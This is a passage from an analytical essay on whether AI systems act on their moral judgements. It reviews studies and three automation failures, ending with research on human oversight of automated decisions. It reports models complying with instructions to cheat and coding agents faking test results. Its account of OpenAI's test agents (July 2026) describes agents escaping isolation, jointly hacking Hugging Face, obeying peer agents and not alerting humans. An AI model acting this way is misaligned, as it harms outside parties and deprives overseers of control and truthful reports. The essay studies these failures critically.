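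Zhu and Lazar's most damaging criticism of the original scores is that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke MoReBench's own rule that the points should be general. A model could make the right moral point in its essay and get no credit because the checklist worded that point too narrowly. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the checklists to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by 18.4 percentage points on average.

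This reply makes it hard to maintain that leading models can't identify which considerations bear on a moral question. It is much less clear whether they use those considerations to reach their conclusions. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can mention a consideration that has no effect on its conclusion, and that tests like MoReBench have trouble detecting this. They report a similar gap across the field, citing a review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts*. Some evaluations examine a model's justifications, but they typically check surface features such as consistency, not whether the reasons support the decision.

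Kierans and colleagues also separate values from norms. A model can treat harm as important in its answers without showing that it can apply any principle about harm. A utilitarian and a Kantian both care about harm but may reach opposite verdicts, because the utilitarian would add up the harm to everybody affected, while the Kantian would refuse to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that prevented. In the benefits system, a model could list "hardship to the claimants" for every file and still have no settled way to decide when hardship outweighs the rule against double payment.

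### High-minded reasons and ordinary choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked at the kind of reasons models give. They put six well-known dilemmas to 13 models, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. They posed each dilemma in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher.

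They sorted more than 600 answers by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages, people reason about punishment and self-interest ("Heinz will go to prison"). At the middle stages, they appeal to what others expect and to the law, and at the highest, to abstract principles, such as a right to life that outweighs property. About half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4, which is about law and social order, and only about a fifth at stages 5 and 6. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers.

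The wording of the question made no significant difference, and model size made little. Ministral 8B, the smallest of the 13 models, averaged stage 5.17. The choice of dilemma hardly mattered either, with average stages of 5.61 for the trolley problem and 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that training rewards the language of rights and dignity, so models learn it whether or not it is related to how they reach their answers.

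Ventriloquism would produce high-minded language throughout, but such language isn't strong evidence of it, because a professor of ethics might also score 5 or 6 on every dilemma. Kasat and colleagues argue that a system which gives identical outputs to different problems is not reasoning about them. The outputs were identical in stage, however, and two answers at the same stage can appeal to different principles and recommend opposite actions. There is also no reason why a model trained on text should go through the same stages as a growing child.

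The mismatch between reasons and choices is more troubling. The models' justifications and choices were strongly associated overall, but some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, regularly gave higher-stage justifications for choices that better fitted a lower stage. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1.

This is weak evidence of a system that can judge but doesn't act on its judgement, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. Someone can refuse to steal the drug from fear of prison or from respect for the druggist's rights, so assigning a stage to the refusal takes some interpretation. The "action" was also only a choice stated in an answer.

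### Verdicts that change with the wording

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ask whether a model's choices are orderly enough to express any consistent policy, not which answers are right. If the choices aren't that orderly, it makes little sense to argue about whether the policy is good.

In one of their three scenarios, an AI agent that monitors an industrial plant detects a leak. Its instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, but an engineer on site asks it to enter the code that would stop the spill. Entering the code and refusing are both defensible. The researchers wrote the scenario in five wordings with the same facts, and at five levels of harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each combination 100 times.

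A model with a coherent policy should meet four conditions. It should make the same choice whatever the wording. It may switch from waiting to acting as the harm grows, but it should not switch back. It should not choose at random, intervening in half of the identical runs and waiting in the rest. When new information settles the matter, such as the manager's permission, it should take the option that everyone now prefers.

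None of the nine models tested met all four conditions in all three scenarios. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. For eight of the nine models, the largest change from rewording was more than 50 points. Good results in one scenario didn't predict good results in another. On an overall scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for the chemical spill and 0.21 for a scenario about whether to answer a bank customer's question or refer her to the privacy policy.

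Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models cannot currently have aligned values. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because they chose dilemmas with two defensible options, where a model is most likely to waver, and the models still responded sensibly to some factors. The choices moved back and forth noticeably as the stakes rose in only five of 27 combinations of model and scenario. In a scenario about selling a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the sale 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it was half her pension.

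Wavering between two defensible options is a problem because customers with the same needs and income should get the same treatment. Here, the wording of the agent's files could decide which treatment they got. The models also failed where only one option was defensible. In one scenario, the bank's legal team had warned that its internal documents contained errors, and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes insisted on giving her the details anyway. It chose wrongly in nearly three in ten of the versions of that scenario that had only one defensible option.

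A high score is not evidence of good judgement either. A one-line program that enters the code if and only if a manager has approved would score a perfect 1 for the chemical spill, but it would wait for approval while the spill reached the school. The benefits system's rule against double payment is just as consistent, but its consistency did not help the hostel residents. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that training models to score well could make them more rigid. They offer the four conditions as a minimum that any acceptable system must meet, whatever its values.

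Other researchers have found the same sensitivity with simpler questions. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed models' verdicts by relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Haas and colleagues cite cases in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

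Even a much steadier model could be a problem at the scale of the benefits agency. Suppose rewording a claimant's file, without changing any fact in it, reverses the model's verdict 1% of the time, which would be an excellent result in a laboratory. If the agency reworded a million files and ran them all again, 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 verdicts would change. If only one verdict in each of these pairs can be right, the two runs contain 10,000 mistakes between them, or 5,000 per run on average, plus any mistakes that appear in both.

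What the agency should do depends on how the reversals are distributed. If every claim has about a 0.5% chance of going wrong under any given wording, the agency could run each file in five wordings and use the majority decision. Only about one claim in the million would then still come out wrong, provided the mistakes are independent.

Or perhaps the decisions on 980,000 claims never change and those on the other 20,000 are coin tosses. A majority vote wouldn't help with those 20,000, since its result would also be a coin toss. But five wordings of a coin-toss claim would all agree only one time in sixteen, so checking for disagreement would find about 18,750 of them. At ten minutes per claim, caseworkers could decide these in less than two working years, compared with close to a hundred for the full million.

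Neither remedy detects a model that is wrong in the same way under all five wordings. If the reversals mostly affect people who write in a second language, the rate for them is much higher than the overall rate of 1%.

### Carrying out dishonest instructions

A model's answers about what is right may be a poor guide to what it does when someone gives it a task. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested conduct with a standard cheating experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. A participant rolls a die ten times in private, reports the results and earns one cent for each point reported. Honest reporting earns about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes earns 60.

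In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for a person or a machine to do the reporting for them. About a quarter of the instructions called for some dishonesty, and people did not request significantly more of it from machines than from humans. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to language models. When told to be honest, nearly all the humans and models complied. When told to cheat fully, about half of the humans refused, although they stood to earn money by complying, while the models overwhelmingly complied.

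The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also low, at a few cents. Köbis and colleagues partly addressed this with a further study in which participants could evade tax and cheating harmed others, and the machines were again more compliant than people.

Prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective was a strongly worded ban in the user's own message that named the particular kind of cheating, though many of the human agents who refused needed no such ban. Somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating to ban it, which brings back the difficulty of judging everything at design time.

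The experiment doesn't show why the machines complied. They may not have classed the false reports as wrong, or they may have classed them as wrong and filed them anyway.

Köbis and colleagues also found that the way people give instructions to a machine affects how honest they are. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules stating which number the machine should report for each roll, and about half were when they chose which examples to train it on. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

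The last figure probably overstates how many people meant to cheat, because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Even so, people who would not tell a machine to lie will give it a goal that lying would help it reach. This matters more for AI agents than for older software, because agents usually receive goals rather than rules. A manager who tells the benefits system to cut spending may never have to say whose payments it should stop.

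More scrupulous machines could also have drawbacks. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who choose AI agents to deal with other people for them. In the model, a technology that increases cooperation at first can make cooperative people rarer over time and so destroy the demand for itself. Nobody has observed this in practice.

Agents may also cheat without being told to. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent has to write a function that passes a set of checks, one of which contradicts the specification. An honest agent follows the specification, lets the check fail and reports the problem, while a dishonest one writes the expected answer into the code so that the check passes. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the only kind of pressure that raised the rate of cheating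 was telling the agent that it had already failed several times and that the team leader had criticised it.

To study the influence of other agents, the researchers have a teammate post a message in the group chat. The teammate says either that it faked the same check and that everyone does, or that it left the check failing and explained why. Sometimes the agent also learns that a human auditor reads the chat. The task and the temptation stay the same, so the researchers can separate the effects of the teammate's example and of surveillance, which incident reports usually mix together.

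### Whether longer reasoning makes models behave better

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that giving models more time made them act less well in a set of economic games. This suggests that a shortage of time is not what keeps machines from acting well. The paper's title alludes to a disputed finding that people who decide quickly share more than those who stop to think.

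Their main game has four players. Suppose each starts with 100 points and may keep them or put them in a common pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among the four. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200. But each player's 100 points become 200 in the pot, and only 50 of those come back to her, so she does better by keeping her points whatever the others do.

GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When the researchers had it work through 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33%. They then compared ordinary models with models from the same companies that reason at length before answering, with 100 trials each:

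| Company and models | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

Across the games, o1 took about 26 seconds to respond and GPT-4o about 2. When someone had treated a third party unfairly, o1 gave up some of its own payoff to punish them in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning model in all three punishment games, but the effect of reasoning varied from game to game in the DeepSeek and Anthropic models.

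The researchers also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up entirely of o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. The more reasoning models a group had, the less it earned. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each model, cooperation ended below 50%, although GPT-4o had started at 95%.

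The reasoning in these tests was not about morality, so the results don't show that moral deliberation makes machines selfish. In one trial, GPT-4o broke the problem into five steps, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that uses its extra time to calculate its own payoff will find that it does better by keeping the points. Keeping them in a one-off game is also ungenerous at worst, and a model may have assumed that the aim was to score points.

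Claude 3.7 Sonnet's small change, from 99 to 93, is evidence that longer reasoning needn't have this effect. So is the work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which models that had learned to reason about rules against deception committed fewer covert acts. All the models in Li and Shirado's study date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't show how current products behave. But they count against the idea that a machine will act better if it has longer to think. A benefits system that took 20 seconds over each claim could use the time to find reasons for or against paying the hostel residents.

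### From the laboratory to the agency

An agency would run a language model with its own instructions, files, tools and technical settings, any of which can change the results, so the model may not behave as its published test scores suggest. Libert and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario in which an AI trader can act illegally on inside information. One setting, temperature, controls how random a model's choice of words is. At the lowest temperature, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs, so a tester who used only that setting would have reported a fairly law-abiding model. At a moderate temperature, it broke the law in 53.3% of runs.

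Laboratory scenarios also tend to be short. Libert and colleagues give the agent a scripted history and a single decision between two actions. They reasonably argue that a model which is unstable under such controlled conditions won't be stable under looser ones. But an agent that passes may still go wrong after three hundred steps, or when it has to notice for itself that a decision is a moral one. In the laboratory, being offered a choice between obeying an instruction and preventing a poisoning is a strong hint that the decision is moral.

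Rare failures are also hard to detect by testing. In the insider-trading scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B hardly ever broke the law in 300 runs at each temperature, a much better result than DeepSeek's. But a model that fails 1% of the time would still complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. So a tester cannot confidently rule out a 1% failure rate after 300 clean runs, and that rate would again mean 10,000 failures in a million decisions. To be equally confident of no more than ten failures in a million, the tester would need about 300,000 clean runs.

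The agency could get that many by running the model on old claims, without letting it pay or refuse anyone, and comparing its decisions with the caseworkers'. This would cost little and use real files. But the caseworkers' mistakes would make the comparison less reliable, and a model that copied them would look accurate. And if no hostel burned down in the years the files cover, even 300,000 clean runs would not show how the model handles a fire.

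## Three case records of automated action in bulk

Tests can miss the circumstances in which a system fails. Investigators of a real failure know those circumstances and can find out who knew what at the time. In three cases, they have published enough to answer four questions about each: how many actions the system took and how fast, whether anyone or anything judged if the actions were right, whether a machine able to judge would have helped, and what stopped the system.

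The cases are a trading firm's 45-minute malfunction in 2012, an Australian welfare scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They can't show how often automation goes wrong, because only failures lead to inquiries.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made over four million unintended trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the events in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

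The fault was in the firm's order router, a program that divides a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. If a customer wants 10,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 1,000 each. If it doesn't count the shares it has already bought, it will keep buying past 10,000.

Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the software, and nobody tested whether the old function still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and no second technician checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. As a result, when certain orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they started the old function, which no longer had a working counter.

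In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

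Nothing in the process judged whether the trades were right. One part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Even a machine with excellent moral judgement would have needed that same information. Buying a hundred shares for a customer is innocent unless she already has all the shares she asked for. Once the router has the information, it doesn't need moral judgement, because a program can compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. The SEC lists this comparison among the controls that Knight lacked.

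Knight seems to fit Wiener's problem only in part. No human can review 1,500 trades a second, but people at the firm had other opportunities to act. From 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff, naming the router and the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account, which had a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit within the first second. Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The program staff used to monitor positions raised no alarm, didn't display the limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

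Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight's technicians first tried to find the fault, which lay in a nine-year-old piece of forgotten code. Forty-five minutes was little time for that, or for judging individual trades, but it was enough for someone with permission to stop everything and investigate afterwards. Knight also had the technology for a faster halt, since it already had an automatic cut-off for certain strategies of one trading group.

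Knight had also received a warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send out mistaken orders.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

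The scheme relied on income averaging. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme often took her total for the year and assumed she had earned it evenly.

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a person without work gets $500 a fortnight. She can earn up to $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights, and correctly receives $500 in each.

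Her tax record shows that she earned $26,000 that year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights, as if she had earned $1,000 in each. Someone who earned $1,000 would be due:

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

So Mia seems to have received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a repayment letter for $5,850 (13 × $450), although she owes nothing.

If Mia had earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. It goes wrong when earnings vary, as they often do for people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially likely to suffer, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Another version of his article, at Austaxpolicy, reports that about 53% of casual workers in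 2014 had pay that varied between pay periods.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), found much evidence that people had known about the problem. *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in the legal journal LSJ, describes how officials outlined the scheme in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", but the government went ahead with the scheme the following year.

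By late 2016, as LSJ reports elsewhere, Robodebt was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, or one every 30 seconds, day and night. That volume was large but manageable, since about 90 caseworkers could have spent ten minutes on each notice, and about 530 could have spent an hour. Robodebt did its harm by lasting for years. Over its whole life, it raised debts against an average of about 1,750 people a week, while Knight's router made nearly that many trades in a second.

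The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that replaced the one responsible for the scheme, lists victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts among those who raised concerns. Tribunals rejected averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

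The departments' own lawyers did little to stop robodebt. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, describes how one legal team sought advice in September 2017 to justify averaging when people were already questioning whether it was lawful. The Commission's preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light", and public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings.

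A machine able to judge might have helped. A language model with Mia's file might have detected that she claimed nothing for half the year, inferred that she had probably been working then, and requested her payslips. But an ordinary rule requiring proof of fortnightly earnings before the agency raised any debt could have achieved the same thing. The designers left out such a rule because the scheme was supposed to work without one.

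Suppose the model had instead concluded that the whole scheme was unlawful. Officials who disregarded their lawyers had no obvious reason to listen to software, and they could have rewritten its instructions. The model would have made a difference only if it could refuse to send the letters. Refusing would have been right in this case, but few people would want an agency's software to overrule the government whenever it disagreed about the law. Less drastically, the model could have recorded its objection in every file. Hundreds of thousands of written objections would have been harder to lose than one piece of legal advice, although senior officials might still have ignored them.

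The Federal Court stopped the scheme in late 2019, when it ruled the scheme unlawful in a test case brought by Deanna Amato. The government had averaged her pay from six months of work over a whole year. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Miscalculation*, the government has since refunded or reduced the debts it raised by averaging tax data. This can't undo all the harm to people who, the Commission wrote, "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

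The tribunals could not do what the court did, because cancelling one person's debt left everyone else's in place. The Commission recommended that the agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases with significant legal implications, and that the new review body publish such decisions. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

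Ministers and officials chose an unlawful policy and could have had clerks carry it out by hand, so one could argue that automation had little to do with what happened. But clerks would have needed far longer to reach 400,000 people, and each would have had the chance to look at a file like Mia's and see that the sum made no sense. It is unclear whether anyone would have listened to them.

### OpenAI's agents

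In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents got around these restrictions, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an independent one. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

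Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Qubit's Hungarian article *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* gives exact figures of 1,206 and 688, and reports about 17,600 actions in the attack. Spread evenly over two days, that would be about one action every ten seconds for all the agents together. People could hardly have read all the messages, but this rate of action is very slow compared with that of Knight's router.

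Such agents write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators can read it afterwards. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often recognised they were doing something nobody had intended. They found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Some agents considered whether joining in would be ethical.

These doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents active on a shared message board as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined. Many had tasks with no solution and joined to learn how the test would score them, and many joined to help the other agents. One acknowledged that attacking an outside company was beyond its intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

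A few agents did hold back. One judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another continued the attack but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought the ethical risk was too great. During the break-in, a third asked the group for consent to send a data owner a polite e-mail requesting access. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person.

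OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no authority to interfere with an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead as if it had received permission. It had sensibly questioned its authority, but then relied on an agent that had no more authority than it did.

OpenAI also says that "some agents" refused, and quotes written refusals from two, whereas Wijk and colleagues describe only one that declined entirely. The accounts may draw on different transcripts, so they need not conflict. Either way, only a small minority of agents refused.

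None of the agents tried to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues scanned about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered reporting the hacking or other misconduct, and found between three and six. One thought reporting wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to reach anybody and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, and treated the other agents as if they were in charge.

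These findings are less certain than they may seem from the numbers. Wijk and colleagues report that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, although the investigators say they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the incident. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts.

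The findings about ethical doubts rest on the least evidence, because the investigators ran automated classifiers over only 10 to 30 transcripts. If they used 30, chosen at random, and one contained a refusal, the true rate of refusal could plausibly be anywhere from about one agent in a thousand to one in six. The finding that over 90% of 533 agents joined is firmer, and it limits how common refusal can have been during the main attack. But it doesn't show how many agents had moral doubts before joining.

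Even so, this is much better evidence than the early press reports were of machines that judge but don't act on their judgement, because the same agent's transcript sometimes contains both the doubt and the act.

Two reservations remain. The first is that recognising an action as out of scope isn't the same as judging it wrong. A plumber who mends a tap that wasn't on his list has gone beyond his instructions but done nothing immoral. The relevant evidence of moral judgement comes from the agents that called the attack unethical or malicious, and there are fewer of them. The second is that what an agent writes may not be what determines its actions, as with the high-minded reasons that models give in tests.

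Better moral judgement would have made little difference to an agent that had already written that the attack was wrong. It needed to give that judgement more weight, or to have a way of acting on it. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. If that is right, the models could behave much better without a better grasp of ethics.

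A separate system might also have flagged the agents' actions. OpenAI has monitoring systems that check its models' reasoning for misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also concludes that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for.

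People at OpenAI had already received warnings, so detection alone wouldn't have been enough. In late May, a team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents on a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the technical report, says that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

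OpenAI's shorter account leaves out the June alert but mentions the observation in May. In early July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service, and the security team repaired the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't know what the other team had seen. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes the technical report as saying that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", where the shorter account says "should have".

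Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face at its height. It declined on 12 July, largely because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended together. Other agents turned to OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July another security alert led staff to start shutting the tests down.

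### What the three cases have in common

Each case supports a different reading of the gap. Knight supports the reading about time, at least after the market opened. The Robodebt software only did arithmetic on an annual total, so it couldn't judge anything. Many people did judge the scheme, but they had no effect on it. At OpenAI, some of the machines produced a judgement and then acted against it.

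None of the three is a clear example of a wrong that shows only in the total. Knight comes closest, because each trade looked ordinary by itself. But every trade beyond what the customer had ordered was a mistake, and comparing it with the order would have shown this. Mia's false debt would have been wrong even if she had been the only person to get one. These cases don't show that defensible decisions rarely add up to harm, because inquiries usually begin when someone can point to a fault, and nobody can do that when every decision was defensible.

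The cases also differ in who was harmed by the delay, and a person who can stop an automated process will probably do so sooner if she is the one being harmed. Knight was losing its own money, about $10 million a minute on average, and it stopped within the hour. The Australian government expected to gain money from Robodebt, which mostly harmed people who had little power to stop it. OpenAI's tests harmed another company while its own staff were getting results they wanted.

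In every case somebody had a warning before the main harm began:

| Case | Early warning | Main harm begins | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 8:01 a.m., automated e-mails | 9:30 a.m., market opens | About 10:15 a.m. |
| Robodebt | November 2014, legal advice | 2015, scheme starts | November 2019 |
| OpenAI's agents | Late May 2026, staff see unauthorised activity | 11 July, agents break into Hugging Face | From 19 July, staff stop the tests |

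The time between the warning and the harm was 89 minutes at Knight, several months for Robodebt and about six weeks at OpenAI. So people had enough time to prevent the harm, even where events later moved too fast for anyone to judge them. They lacked a rule requiring whoever received the warning to act on it or, in the case of Robodebt, the willingness to act.

Warnings are easier to recognise afterwards, though. The legal advice on Robodebt was clear enough when the department received it, but the e-mails at Knight were routine messages that nobody had asked staff to watch. OpenAI's on-call engineers got an alert about suspicious activity during a test of hacking ability, when such activity is expected. If they had stopped every test that set off an alarm, they might have had no tests left to run. Whether they were careless depends partly on how many earlier alarms were false.

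## Studies of people who check automated decisions

When nobody acts on warnings, an obvious remedy is to add a human checkpoint, where a person must or may approve, stop or correct an automated action. Whether this helps depends on how much the person has to check and how well people check.

### How long checking takes

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions. A person who spent one minute checking each action would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Checking a million actions at two minutes each would take 33,333 hours, or about 17 working years.

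Most of that effort would go on actions that failed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, although together they gradually opened a way in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events instead of reading the whole log themselves, and did in hours what would usually take days. That gave them an account short enough to read, but they had to rely on a machine to produce it.

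A person can check decisions before they take effect, while the system is running, or afterwards. If a caseworker has to approve every suspension in advance, she can stop the woman who missed her appointment while in hospital from losing her flat. Checking in advance is the surest protection against a single irreversible act. But every claimant has to wait for the caseworker, who sees one file at a time and so is unlikely to notice that the delays fall mainly on people who move often.

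A supervisor who monitors the system and can stop it doesn't delay its work. She may notice that refusals have doubled since noon, which no single file would show. But she may notice a problem only after it has caused irreversible harm, and she has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider monitoring the hardest part of a supervisor's work to sustain, because supervisors' attention drifts and they get used to oddities.

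An investigator who reviews the work afterwards has time to compare towns, add up each person's delays and trace a repeated fault to its cause, but the review comes too late for the woman who lost her flat.

AI agents make both approval and monitoring harder. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving 40 messages at a minute each would take her 40 minutes of every hour, and she might as well answer many of them herself. If she looked only at overall patterns, she might not recognise a harmful one until the damage was done. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to do more of the oversight before the agent starts.

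### Whether reviewers reduce errors

Many governments rely on officials to check what algorithms decide. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on such oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

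Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, most of the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, it is often in the wrong cases. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who signed. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he gives a more mundane explanation, that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

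Reviewers who overrule correct decisions can add more errors than they remove. Suppose the benefits system gets 1% of a million decisions wrong, and reviewers catch half of the 10,000 errors. If they also reverse 1% of the 990,000 correct decisions, they add 9,900 new errors, and the total rises to 14,900. If the system got 10% wrong, the same reviewers would remove 50,000 errors and add 9,000, and the total would fall from 100,000 to 59,000. So reviewers who are useful when a system is poor can become harmful as it gets better, even if they work exactly as well as before.

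The agency could limit this risk by having people review only refusals. The reviewers' mistakes would then cost the agency money, but they couldn't take a payment away from anyone who was due it.

Green also discusses a case in which reviewers added useful judgement to an algorithm's output. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors in an algorithm's risk scores.

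### Automation bias

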